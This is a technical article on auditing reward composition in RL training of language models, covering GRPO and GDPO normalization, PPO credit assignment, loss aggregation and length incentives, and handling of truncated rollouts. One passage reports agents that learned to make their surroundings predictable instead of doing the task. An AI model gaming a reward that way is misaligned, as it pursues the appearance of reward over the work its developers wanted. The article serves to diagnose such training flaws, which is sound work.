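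To get a share for a whole step, an auditor has to combine groups the way the update did. If the code divides by the standard deviation, every group with any spread has the same advantage variance, so the auditor can take a plain average of the group shares. For the two groups above, this gives correctness 31.6% and length 29.9%. If the code only subtracts the mean, groups with more spread count for more, so the auditor should divide the sum of the covariances by the sum of the variances. This gives 50.7% and 22.8%. A group whose totals are all identical has no share and should be left out. The covariances should not be computed over the whole batch at once, because that would include differences between easy and hard prompts that the baseline removes.

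### Dividing by the standard deviation

The all-correct group has a standard deviation of 0.348, half the first group's 0.697. Dividing by this smaller value makes the advantages almost as large as before.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total minus mean, two correct | 0.895 | 0.335 | −0.245 | −0.985 |
| Advantage, two correct | 1.28 | 0.48 | −0.35 | −1.41 |
| Total minus mean, all correct | 0.395 | −0.165 | 0.255 | −0.485 |
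| Advantage, all correct | 1.14 | −0.47 | 0.73 | −1.39 |

From the first group to the second, A's lead over the mean falls by more than half, but its advantage falls by only about a ninth. Rollout B is the same response with the same reward in both groups, but training pushes the probability of its tokens up in the first and down about as strongly in the second, where bad formatting, above-average KL and slightly above-average length put it below the mean. The format term raises or lowers each advantage by 0.14 in the first group and 0.29 in the second, although its weight is 0.2 in both.

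*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. Under a length penalty, a response that is otherwise equal but ten tokens shorter therefore gets the same advantage as one that solves a problem the other failed. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the division also amplifies noise on prompts where rewards barely vary, because a lower bound on the gradient noise grows in inverse proportion to the reward variance.

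Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, ran this experiment with text-based household agents. Agents earned 10 for completing a task, plus a small reward, with a coefficient of 0.1, when their prediction of the next observation improved. In groups where every attempt failed, only the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions differed between attempts. Cutting the prediction coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 made no visible difference. The largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, and success ended at 0% or 1% in every run. The agents had learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of doing the task. When Wang removed only the division, success returned to the level of a run without the prediction reward.

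(Advantages that large are impossible in a group of four, where the limit is 1.5. Wang's code normalized over every step of every attempt, up to 200 values at once. An auditor has to know which values the code pooled before computing a share.)

Wang notes that the code could have tracked the prediction term's share of the spread, but the runs logged only batch means. The coefficient sweep also couldn't separate the influence of the prediction reward from that of the invalid-action penalty, because the division cancels the coefficient whichever of the two dominates. Measuring each term's share of the variance within each pool would have addressed this directly.

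The division may sometimes help. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools with and without it. Without the division, the model earned as much correctness reward as their best method but never learned the format, and 0% of its test outputs had the right structure, compared with 76% with the division. They describe this as instability, but the different reward scales could also explain it, since correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1. In groups where correctness barely varied, the division would have amplified the format differences, which otherwise stayed small.

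Hu and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the numerator but divides it by the square root of the summed correlations between components. The four advantages in a group still scale together, so every variance share within the group stays the same, but the new divisor changes how much each group counts. With it, A's advantage would fall from 0.27 to 0.14 between the two example groups, roughly in proportion to its lead over the mean.

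### Gates, floors and vetoes

The identity assumes that the logged contributions add up to the total. If the format reward is given only when the answer is correct, C loses its 0.2 in the first group. Although fewer rollouts then receive the format reward, its logged share rises from 6.7% to 9.1% because the gate makes it coincide with correctness. An auditor could attribute the 9.1% to format, to correctness or to both, as with any gated term.

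A floor that raises negative totals to 0 gives both C and D a score of 0, so the update no longer distinguishes them. The four components' shares then add up to 151%, and the residual has a share of −51% because the floor cancels penalties that the components imposed. Treating the residual as a fifth component restores the sum to 100% and shows how much of the update the floor changed.

Some reward designs penalize the same fault in several components. In *Decomposer*, a program that fails to compile gets the same penalty under both faithfulness and readability. A group with one such failure would show large shares for both components, even though the cause is the compilation failure, which isn't logged separately.

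A veto overrides advantages that have already been computed. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a dementia-care agent and replace the advantage of any unsafe conversation with a fixed negative number. Decomposing the reward cannot capture this replacement, so the log needs a separate flag for it. A KL penalty in the loss is also outside the total reward, so it has no share of the reward's variance.

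Even when a variance share is computed correctly, it describes only the advantages. Each advantage then multiplies the gradient of its rollout's tokens, and the way the loss averages over tokens adds a further weighting by length. *Two is better than one* (2026) therefore checked the gradient. It combined a voting score between 0 and 1 with a model confidence score on a different scale. When the code added the two before normalizing, the confidence score dominated the per-token gradient by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy suffered. Checking the gradient is more direct than computing a variance share, but few old runs saved the data needed for it.

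### Normalizing each component first

Liu and colleagues, at NVIDIA, developed GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) to keep distinctions that GRPO's sum hides. It normalizes each component within the group, multiplies by the weights, adds the results and then normalizes across the batch:

$$A_i = \mathrm{BN}\left(\sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)$$

With two rollouts and two yes-or-no checks, GRPO gives the better rollout an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one more check than the other or two more. Before batch normalization (BN), GDPO gives it 0.71 for one extra check and 1.41 for two.

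GDPO doesn't keep every distinction. With equal weights, three rollouts that each pass exactly one of two checks get zero advantage even if they pass different ones, contrary to what Liu and colleagues suggest. Each rollout that passes one check fails the other, so the two normalized components are exact opposites and cancel.

Each tool-calling figure below is an average over five runs. AIME is a mathematics competition, and the length term in the AIME runs rewarded responses that stayed within 4,000 tokens.

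| Task and model size | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, 3B | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over 4,000 tokens | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, 7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
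| | Over 4,000 tokens | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

On AIME, neither method beat the untrained model. At 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO scored 6.3 points higher than GRPO, meaning it lost less accuracy as training shortened the answers. GRPO was slightly ahead in a few other comparisons, such as the easier MATH problems at 7 billion parameters (94.1% against 93.9%).

Under GDPO, as under GRPO, correctness dipped early while the easier length reward climbed, and moderate cuts to the length weight changed little. Under GRPO, the weight may matter so little partly because the within-group division cancels it in any group where correctness is tied. That can't be the whole explanation, since GDPO applies its weights after the division and was about as insensitive. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gap in difficulty between the two objectives. Gating, which gives the length reward only for correct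 answers, worked better than reweighting. With gating, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, with 12.3% of responses over the length limit. Changes to the length weight also had a steadier effect.

The same configured weights mean different things in GRPO and GDPO runs. Olaleye and colleagues show that GDPO gives each component an effective weight of $w_k/\sigma_k$ on each prompt. In the four-rollout example, the raw KL has a standard deviation of 5.5 and correctness has one of 0.5. With the same configuration and the KL penalty still in the reward, switching to GDPO reduces the KL share from 11.9% to 1.1% and raises the length share from 18.1% to 29.8%. The β of 0.02 made sense as a penalty per unit of KL, but under GDPO it sets the importance of KL relative to correctness. The effective weight also varies by prompt, so lengths ranging from 996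 to 1,000 tokens end up with the same spread as lengths ranging from 200 to 1,000.

Setting all four weights to 1 gives the wrong but tidy C 1.24 before batch normalization and the correct but untidy B −0.53. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a way of combining normalized rewards that prevents an auxiliary reward from lifting a response the primary reward disfavours above one it favours.

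Correlated components raise another difficulty. Olaleye and colleagues remove the correlations before applying the weights, which can make a reward's effective weight very different from its configured one. With two rewards weighted $a$ and $b$, the lighter one gets a negative effective weight once their correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a mathematics run where the correctness and format rewards were nearly identical, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 although its configured weight was positive. On tool calling with three or four rewards, their method earned more training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, but its held-out accuracy was slightly lower.

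The most negative report on separate normalization comes from Verma, whose search agent collapsed under a plain sum. Verma normalized five reward channels separately in four successive versions, and none beat a single gated reward. Verma argues that separate normalization produces contradictory gradients because answer quality, grounding and search cost rise together. The method shares GDPO's initials, but Verma says it is a decomposition separate from NVIDIA's algorithm. One version crashed or became unstable, another ran out of memory around step 213, and the best score of the first was never measured. The results justify caution with five overlapping channels on a small budget, but are weak evidence about GDPO itself.

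Hu and colleagues ran a better test, though they were promoting a rival method. Across four coding benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other with models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at 7 billion. GDPO's advantage probably depends on the task and the mix of rewards.

Song and colleagues replace standardization with ranks because of ties. If seven of eight rollouts score 0 on some component and one scores 1, standardizing gives each of the seven −0.38, even though 0 is the usual score in that group. The ranking formula still gives them −0.14, so it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ranks also discard the size of the differences between scores, so an auditor can't work out the balance of terms from raw variances and has to compute the ranks first.

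### Rescaled reward-model scores

Reward model scores have no natural unit, so PPO code sometimes divides them by a running standard deviation and clips extreme values. Doing this before adding the KL and length terms changes the weight of those terms relative to the score.

Suppose the code divides only the raw score by a running standard deviation, which is 2 early in training and falls to 0.5 as the responses become more alike. A one-point improvement in the raw score adds 0.5 to the reward at first and 2 later. With β fixed at 0.05, a unit of KL offsets 0.1 raw points early on and 0.025 later. Relative to the raw score, the KL and length penalties have both fallen to a quarter of their early strength, though no configured weight has changed. An adaptive KL controller would eventually raise β to compensate, but nothing would adjust the length penalty. If the code instead divides the complete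 sum, all the terms scale together and their balance stays the same.

Clipping has the reverse effect for the best and worst responses. With a ceiling of 3, normalized scores of 3.5 and 6 both become 3, so length, KL and any other terms account for all the remaining variance between the two responses. If scores rise faster than the running average adjusts, more of the batch reaches the ceiling, and the policy can start optimizing for brevity when its learned scores are high. Subtracting a running mean is harmless by comparison because it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, although it can change which scores reach the ceiling.

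### How far back a final score reaches

A variance share treats each rollout as having one advantage. PPO gives every token its own, using generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Without discounting, the formula is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where $V_t$ is the value model's prediction at token $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward given at that token. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, makes the estimates less noisy by giving less weight to what happens later. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives 0.95 as a common default for language models.

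Training usually applies the reward model's score or the result of the correctness check at the last token, so its effect on earlier tokens shrinks by a factor of λ for each step back.

| Steps before the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻²² | 0.00004 | 1 |

Each token's KL penalty enters its own advantage at full weight, while the final score is discounted by λ at every step back from the end. For a token 100 steps from the end whose log ratio to the reference policy is 0.5, with β = 0.02 and λ = 0.95, the penalty lowers the advantage by 0.01, while a final score of 1 directly adds only 0.006. In the reward total, that score is a hundred times larger than the penalty. The KL penalties of later tokens also enter the advantage, but they fade at the same rate as the score and together amount to about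 20 tokens' worth.

These weights are direct, and the value model can supply the remaining credit. If its prediction jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 when the policy finds the key step of a proof, the tokens of that step receive the 0.5 immediately, however far away the final check is. *TPPO* (2026) derives a weight of $\lambda^l$ for a change in the prediction $l$ steps ahead. With a low λ, the credit for early tokens therefore depends more on the value model than on the actual score.

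An inaccurate value model can distort the advantages. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) initialized the value model from a reward model, which tended to score unfinished responses lower. Its predictions therefore rose along the response, early tokens received inflated advantages, and the outputs became much shorter, although the correctness check did not depend on length. They then trained the value model before the run began and used λ = 1 for its targets, while the policy could keep a lower λ. AIME scores rose from 5.6 to 49.0, and their ablations indicate that both changes were necessary.

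*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) sets λ to $1 - 1/(\alpha L)$, where $L$ is the response length. With α = 0.4, the final score reaches the first token with a weight of about 0.08 whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. Each response has its own λ, so one number in the configuration file isn't enough to recompute the balance between the final score and the KL cost.

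## Length incentives that no reward term records

Once every token has an advantage, the training code combines the per-token losses into one number. This step, called loss aggregation, is usually a single line of code. It doesn't appear in any reward column, but it can make a model write longer or shorter answers. If a model rambles after a run with no length term, an auditor should check this line early.

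### Three divisors

The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then averages over responses. DAPO averages over all tokens at once. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which sums the token losses and divides by a fixed constant, such as the maximum response length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

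Each rule amounts to dividing a rollout's advantage by a length. Write $L_i$ for the length of rollout $i$, $\bar{L}$ for the mean length and $C$ for the constant. Apart from a factor of one over the group size, which all three rules share, the push on each token is

$$\frac{A_i}{L_i} \ \text{(per response)}, \qquad \frac{A_i}{\bar{L}} \ \text{(all tokens)}, \qquad \frac{A_i}{C} \ \text{(fixed constant)}$$

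The table applies these to the four-rollout example, with the mean-centred totals (0.895, 0.335, −0.245 and −0.985) as advantages. The pushes are in thousandths.

| Rule | Divisor | A, 200 tokens | B, 600 tokens | C, 400 tokens | D, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per response | Own length | 4.475 | 0.558 | −0.613 | −0.985 |
| All tokens | Mean length, 550 | 1.627 | 0.609 | −0.445 | −1.791 |
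| Fixed constant | 1,000 | 0.895 | 0.335 | −0.245 | −0.985 |

D's advantage is slightly larger in magnitude than A's, but under per-response averaging, each of A's tokens gets about 4.5 times as strong a push as each of D's. This rule therefore rewards short successes much more strongly per token than it punishes long failures. Under either of the other rules, each of D's tokens gets a push 10% stronger than each of A's.

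Adding up the pushes over whole responses gives a different result. Under per-response averaging, the positive rollouts and the negative rollouts have the same total magnitude, 1.23, because the advantages sum to zero. Under all-token averaging, each rollout counts in proportion to its length. A and B contribute a positive push of 179 + 201 = 380, and C and D contribute a negative push of 98 + 985 = 1,083, with both totals divided by 2,200 tokens. Dividing by a constant instead leaves the ratio at 380 to 1,083.

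All-token averaging and division by a constant differ in overall scale. If the mean response length doubles during a run, all-token averaging halves each token's weight, while dividing by a fixed constant leaves it unchanged. The effect of all-token averaging also depends on which tokens the code counts. If the code averages over one group at a time, prompts with long responses get less weight per token. If it averages over small pieces of the batch that each hold one response, the result is per-response averaging, even if the setting is called "all-token".

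### The reward hidden in per-response averaging

To find out whether a rule pushes length in some direction, one can compare it with the exact gradient of the expected reward. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive this gradient as

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability of token $t$ given the text before it. The token terms are added up, with no division by length. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from $R$ changes nothing on average, and dividing by a fixed constant changes only the size of the step. Division by a constant therefore adds no length incentive of its own.

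Per-response averaging replaces $R$ in this formula with $(R-b)/L$. On the first update after sampling, with the baseline held fixed, it follows the exact gradient for a run whose reward is

$$R_{\text{eff}} = \frac{R - b}{L}$$

GRPO's loss reinforces responses that beat the baseline more strongly when they are shorter, and penalizes responses that fall below it less when they are longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared this loss with PPO's published objective and concluded that, if correctness is the only reward, correct answers get shorter and wrong answers get longer.

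| Rule | Push on correct responses | Push on wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Per response | Shorter | Longer |
| All tokens, large batch | Almost none | Almost none |
| All tokens, one small group | Slightly shorter | Slightly longer |
| Fixed constant | None | None |

The small-group effect arises because a response's own length is part of the divisor. In the four-rollout example, D accounts for 1,000 of the divisor's 2,200 tokens. In a batch of 2,000 rollouts, its share would be negligible.

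With a composite reward, the direction of the length incentive depends on the sign of the advantage rather than on correctness. In the all-correct group from the previous section, per-response averaging would push B and D to be longer because their advantages are negative.

An explicit length penalty may fail to offset the hidden incentive. Suppose D had stopped at 900 tokens and nothing else had changed. Its length penalty would be 0.05 smaller and its advantage would be −0.935. Dividing by length gives an effective reward of −1.04 thousandths at 900 tokens and −0.99 at 1,000, so D's effective reward is higher at the longer length, even though the configuration subtracts 0.5 per 1,000 tokens.

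The division also distorts the length penalty. With a penalty of $c$ per token, the length term contributes $c(\bar{L}/L - 1)$ to the effective reward, which falls by $c\bar{L}/L^2$ for each extra token. Dividing by the mean length instead would make it fall by a constant $c/\bar{L}$ per token. Per-response averaging therefore multiplies the penalty's strength by $(\bar{L}/L)^2$, or about 7.6 for A and 0.3 for D. A linear penalty meant to stop long, failing answers would be 25 times as strong on an answer of 200 tokens as on one of 1,000.

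### How accuracy changes the direction

Since the lengths of correct and wrong responses move in opposite directions, the effect on average length depends on how many of each there are. Suppose correctness is the only reward and all responses have similar lengths. At 20% accuracy, a correct response has an advantage of 0.8 and a wrong one −0.2. Wrong responses are four times as common, so the total effects of the two groups are equally strong.

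If training shortens correct responses by 10 tokens and lengthens wrong ones by 10, the average length rises by 6 tokens at 20% accuracy, stays the same at 50%, and falls by 6 at 80%. As accuracy improves, a run could therefore produce longer responses early on and shorter ones later, with no change in its settings.

This calculation assumes that the model can change the lengths of its correct and incorrect responses separately, for example because it fails mostly on recognizable kinds of problem. If it could only lengthen or shorten all responses together, the two pushes would cancel at any accuracy. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, give the same rule of thumb, that high accuracy shortens responses and low accuracy lengthens them. They add that the effect under GRPO is usually modest because the positive and negative contributions roughly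 balance.

### Why published advice conflicts

Per-response averaging weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. In the derivation above, D's tokens get −1.791 under all-token averaging and only −0.985 under per-response averaging. Verma claims the reverse, that all-token averaging spreads the penalty too thinly, and cites Dr. GRPO in support, although Dr. GRPO was designed to replace per-response averaging. Verma therefore advises switching to per-response averaging if responses lengthen while accuracy stays flat. For a model that is mostly wrong, this switch would add the length incentive it was meant to remove.

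Verma is right, however, that long responses have more total influence under all-token averaging. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *EviRover*, build a more careful case on this point. They trained an agent that searches images and the web to locate or count objects, and chose per-response averaging for it. Under all-token averaging, a rollout's weight is its share of the tokens, which in the four-rollout example is 45% for D and 9% for A. They also prove that

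$$\text{positive pull} - \text{negative pull} = N\,\mathrm{Cov}(L, A)$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts. In the example the covariance is −175.75, so the difference is −703, which matches 380 − 1,083. If failures run longer than successes, negative pull dominates the update even though the advantages sum to zero.

Fan and colleagues also calculate how many rollouts effectively contribute to an update:

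$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{CV}^2}$$

Here CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. The four-rollout group counts as 3.1 rollouts. An agent's group can be much more uneven. If seven rollouts take 1,000 tokens each and one takes 10,000, the long rollout has 59% of the weight and the eight count as 2.7.

These formulas correctly describe which rollouts dominate an update, but they don't show which way length drifts. A response's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so the exact gradient also gives long responses more total influence on the update. Dividing by a constant keeps the same imbalance of 380 to 1,083 and adds no length incentive on average. Per-response averaging balances the rollouts but introduces the hidden reward $(R-b)/L$. This may be a serious problem for a search agent, because a failed search receives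 a smaller penalty per token the longer it continues.

The concentration is also probably milder than the formula for $N_{\text{eff}}$ suggests. The gradients of different tokens mostly point in different directions, so their sum grows roughly with the square root of the length. With equal advantages, a 1,000-token response then moves the weights about 2.2 times as far as a 200-token response under all-token averaging. Under per-response averaging, it moves them only about 0.45 times as far, so shorter responses have more influence.

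Excess negative pull can still cause problems. Fan and colleagues point out that a negative update moves probability from the sampled token to the alternatives, which makes the policy more random wherever that token was already likely. Choosing a rule for an agent with very uneven rollouts therefore involves a tradeoff between noisy updates and a length incentive, both of which are legitimate concerns.

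### A compromise between the rules

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging over tokens separately for rollouts with positive and negative advantages, then weighting the two averages by the number of rollouts in each set. This divides each advantage by the mean length of the rollouts with the same sign. In the four-rollout group, the divisor is 400 for A and B and 700 for C and D, so the pushes on A, B, C and D are 2.238, 0.838, −0.350 and −1.407 thousandths.

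In a large group, the divisor hardly depends on any one response's length, so short and long correct answers get nearly the same push per token. The positive and negative pushes also balance exactly with a yes-or-no reward, but not quite with a composite reward, because advantages of the same sign differ in size. Here the positive pushes total 0.95 and the negative ones 1.55, compared with 0.69 and 1.97 under all-token averaging.

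Huang and colleagues tested three aggregation rules on two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, with two sets of mathematics problems. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. Everything except the aggregation rule stayed the same. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks at the best checkpoint and at the last step.

| Training data and model | Per response, best / last | All tokens, best / last | Balanced, best / last |
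|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, 7B | 35.8% / 34.5% | 36.0% / 33.6% | 36.3% / 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k, 1.7B | 49.5% / 44.8% | 48.8% / 43.6% | 49.3% / 47.0% |
| Polaris, 7B | 34.1% / 31.7% | 35.4% / 32.9% | 34.2% / 33.2% |
| Polaris, 1.7B | 48.1% / 46.1% | 48.4% / 43.5% | 48.8% / 46.4% |

The balanced rule finished highest in three of the four settings, by 0.3 to 2.1 points, and all-token averaging finished lowest in three. Huang and colleagues conclude that all-token averaging suits the 7B model, whose response lengths varied more, while per-response averaging suits the 1.7B model, whose wrong answers were longer relative to its correct ones. The 7B model's best checkpoints fit this account, but its final accuracy on DAPO-17k was higher with per-response averaging. The differences are too small for an auditor to infer much about a model's accuracy from its aggregation rule.

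### Two experiments with opposite results

The direct evidence on length comes from experiments that removed the division by response length. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics from the MATH dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty. Responses grew under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. When the reward levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, with no loss of accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra pretraining on mathematics showed a similar difference in length.

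The derivation predicts this for a weak model that is often wrong. But Dr. GRPO also removes the extra weight that dividing by the standard deviation gives to very hard problems. Such problems tend to get long, wrong answers, so removing the weight could explain some of the difference.

Liu, Yin and colleagues found the opposite. Their method, LUSPO, modifies GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), which uses one probability ratio per response instead of one per token and averages the loss over each response's tokens. LUSPO multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. On a validation set, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 3,940 tokens per response after LUSPO and 2,611 after GSPO, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct averaged 11,014 and 6,757. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was also higher after LUSPO than after GSPO, at 14.7% against 11.8% for the smaller model and 83.6%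 against 76.7% for the larger one.

So removing the same division shortened responses in one experiment and lengthened them in the other. Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to clipping. GSPO clips whole responses rather than single tokens, and their thresholds were tighter for negative advantages (0.002) than for positive ones (0.0025). More wrong responses therefore dropped out of the update, while the pressure on correct answers to be short remained. One of their comparisons supports this. With the same data and settings, a vision-language model's responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, although both methods average per response.

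Accuracy may also have contributed. The 30-billion-parameter model could solve 60% of AIME 2024 before training, so it probably solved many of its training problems too. The vision-language model's responses became much shorter under GSPO on one dataset, but grew longer when the researchers added harder mathematics problems. They attribute the growth to the more complex reasoning those problems require. Lower accuracy would also have made the responses longer.

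All of these runs also had a penalty of up to 0.3 for responses near the length limit. Both methods used the same reward, so the penalty alone can't explain the gap between them, but a run without any length term would isolate the aggregation rule more cleanly.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a fine-tuning method that learned from both correct and wrong responses produced longer outputs than a version that learned only from correct ones, as one would expect if lightly penalized failures drive the growth. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on only positive samples with training on only negative ones. Because per-response averaging would bias the two toward different lengths, the paper repeats the comparison with Dr. GRPO's loss. The performance trends stayed the same, so the length bias had not produced them.

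### When length grows for other reasons

Responses may grow longer for reasons other than the aggregation rule. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained several models with no KL penalty and compared runs with and without length penalties. With all-token averaging and no length penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base ended up writing more than 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024 and solved 19.5% of them. The best run with a length penalty used about 6,600 tokens and solved 24.7%. All-token averaging adds almost no length incentive in a large batch, so the growth probably had another cause, such as longer attempts being correct more often during training.

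Nohara and colleagues' preliminary runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base do show a difference between the rules. Under per-response averaging, wrong answers became much longer than correct ones and training was unstable. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 trained stably under the same rule. They attribute the instability to the base model's greater initial variation in response length within a prompt. Its coefficient of variation was 1.10, compared with 0.45 for the distilled model. When lengths vary that much, dividing by each response's length gives tokens in different responses very unequal weights. This mirrors Fan and colleagues' concern about all-token averaging and is consistent with the estimate that a different set of rollouts dominates under each rule.

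The number of updates per batch can also affect response length. When Nohara and colleagues sampled responses to 512 prompts and split them into updates of 32 prompts each, the responses of Qwen3-1.7B-Base became shorter and its validation scores fell. When they sampled 64 prompts and made a single update, responses lengthened throughout and validation scores held steady. The smaller batches also kept the sampling and training engines in closer agreement. A log of rewards alone would not show that this setting had reversed the trend in length.

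### What to log

The log should record the aggregation rule as the code implements it, including which tokens the divisor counts, because the name of an algorithm or library isn't enough to identify the rule. Liu, Chen and colleagues list five open-source codebases, including verl, whose PPO loss divides by response length even though PPO's published objective doesn't. Huang and colleagues (2026) describe all-token averaging as verl's default. They also class Dr. GRPO as all-token averaging, although it divides by a constant.

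A few numbers per step then show what the rule did. These are the values for the four-rollout group:

| Quantity | Value | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, positive and negative advantage | 400 and 700 tokens | Whether failures run longer than successes |
| Length gap between correct and wrong, divided by mean length | −0.55 | The same gap by correctness, in a form comparable across runs |
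| Summed token weight, positive and negative | 380 and 1,083 | Which side dominates under all-token averaging or a fixed constant |
| Share of tokens clipped, positive and negative | Not defined in the example | Whether clipping has removed one side of the update |

Nohara and colleagues measure the length gap between correct and incorrect answers. This measure is worth keeping alongside the split by advantage, because a composite reward can give correct answers negative advantages.

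Most trainers already log a policy loss, which contains some of the same information. On the first update after sampling, the probability ratios are all about 1, so the loss is minus the average advantage under the chosen rule. In the four-rollout group, that is 0 under per-response averaging, 0.32 under all-token averaging (703/2,200) and 0.18 with a constant of 1,000. In Huang and colleagues' 7B runs, the loss stayed far above zero under all-token averaging because wrong answers were longer, while it stayed close to zero under the other two rules. A loss above zero is a sign that length and advantage are correlated, but it isn't harmful in itself.

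### A short test

If the logs leave the cause of a length change unclear, a short experiment can help. It compares two runs from the same checkpoint, one with per-response averaging and the other with a fixed constant as the divisor. The constant is the mean length at the start (550 in the example), so that the updates begin at a similar size. Both runs reward correctness alone, with no length term and no KL penalty, since a KL penalty in the reward can also penalize longer responses. The prompts, clipping, number of updates per batch and treatment of the standard deviation should be identical, and the length limit should be high enough that few responses reach it.

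To find out why lengths change, one can sample responses to a fixed set of prompts about every 20 steps and plot the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately. If wrong answers get longer and correct ones get shorter only under per-response averaging, the aggregation rule is responsible. If responses lengthen equally in both runs, the more likely cause is that longer attempts succeed more often. Two or three random seeds for each rule would show whether the gap is larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

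The comparison should be made within each prompt because, as a model improves, it stops failing on easy problems and its remaining wrong answers come from hard ones. Suppose it initially fails on an easy problem in 300 tokens and on a hard one in 900, for an average of 600. Once it solves the easy problem, its wrong answers average 900 tokens, although no failed answer has become longer.

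## Truncated, overlong and filtered rollouts

Training code often rescores or removes rollouts before computing the loss, such as those that hit the length limit, time out, or belong to groups whose rewards are all equal. The rules for handling these rollouts can change what the policy learns as much as a reward term does. Excluding a response from the loss gives it an advantage of zero, as if it had scored its group's baseline. If it would otherwise have scored below that baseline, the exclusion works like a bonus that doesn't appear in any reward column.

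### Four treatments of a cut-off response

The simplest treatment is to score a cut-off response like any other. It seldom contains a final answer, so a correctness check usually marks it wrong. The correctness reward therefore usually depends on fitting within the limit as well as on being right. *PAEC* (2026), which trains reasoning models with a 3,072-token limit, describes this as a possible "implicit selection pressure" against very long responses. About a tenth of its responses hit the limit at the start of training, and that share fell as the policy adapted.

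How much this distorts training depends on how many cut-off responses would have been right. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) mentions ESPO, a method that stops some responses early and scores them as failures, with a reported 2.7% rate of stopping responses that would have succeeded. An auditor can estimate the same figure for a length limit by letting a sample of cut-off responses continue past it.

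A learned reward model may not give a cut-off response a lower score, since half of a good essay can still read well. The documentation for Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, part of the TRL training library, recommends addressing this with `missing_eos_penalty`, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any response that doesn't end with an end-of-sequence token, the token that marks a response as finished. The trainer's listed metrics include a count of these tokens but don't list the penalty separately. With a penalty of 1, raising the share of finished responses from 90% to 100% adds 0.1 to the average reward, even if the responses are otherwise no better.

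A soft length penalty also lowers the reward for responses that finish just before the length limit. In *DAPO* (2025), the report on ByteDance's variant of GRPO, the penalty grows from 0 to 1 over the last 4,096 of the 20,480 tokens allowed.

The remaining treatment is masking, which excludes the response from the loss. The table shows each rollout's total minus the group mean under each of the four treatments, applied to D, the rollout that hit the limit in the four-rollout example. The penalties are added to the example's existing length term.

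| Treatment of D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | 0.895 | 0.335 | −0.245 | −0.985 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 1.145 | 0.585 | 0.005 | −1.735 |
| Soft penalty, 0 at 600 tokens to 1 at 1,000 | 1.145 | 0.585 | 0.005 | −1.735 |
| Masked in the loss only | 0.895 | 0.335 | −0.245 | None |
| Dropped before the baseline | 0.567 | 0.007 | −0.573 | None |

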